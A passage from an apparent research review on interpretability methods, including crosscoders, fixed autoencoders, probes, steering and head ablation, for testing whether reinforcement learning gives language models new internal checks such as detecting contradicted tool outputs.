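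Separate autoencoders have the same problem, because feature 12 in one has no relation to feature 12 in another. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) therefore trains one autoencoder on activations from the base model and all later checkpoints, then keeps it fixed. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, so this method would miss a check that the model makes halfway through its response.

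A *crosscoder* is an autoencoder that learns one set of features for several models, with separate directions for each model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through pretraining, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses them to compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares a distilled reasoning model with its base and steers features that affect the word "wait". *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) is the closest application to tool use and studies a model trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. A feature that appears only in the trained model could still be a response to the format of tool calls, so it needs the same tests for wording.

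### What would support a claim of emergence

Suppose a team wants to show that reinforcement learning taught a model to notice when a program's output contradicts the model's own total. The team could prepare pairs of traces that are identical except that the output matches the total in one and contradicts it in the other, and label each trace by comparing the two numbers. They would run every checkpoint on the same pairs, so changes in the model's writing style couldn't affect the result.

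If a probe passed the tests for wording and separated the pairs equally well at every checkpoint, it would show that the model already represented the contradiction before training. The team would then have to attribute any increase in repairs to a change in how the model used that information. If the probe separated the pairs poorly in the starting model but improved over several independent training runs, training probably improved the representation itself.

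The team would also need to steer the starting model by adding the direction. If this made the model repair contradictions, it could already produce the behavior, and training had made the behavior easier to trigger. If steering failed in the starting model but worked later, the evidence for a new behavior would be stronger, though a different direction might have worked in the starting model. To show that the representation matters, the team would remove it at each checkpoint and count the correct final answers, including those on traces where nothing was wrong.

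None of these studies carries out the whole program. Lee and colleagues come closest, because they disabled the same heads before and after reinforcement learning and recorded the effect on the model's checks. Repeating their experiment at every saved checkpoint, with the same demonstrations in each prompt and a new search for the most important heads each time, would show whether training gradually concentrated the check in three heads or the base model already had an equally small set.
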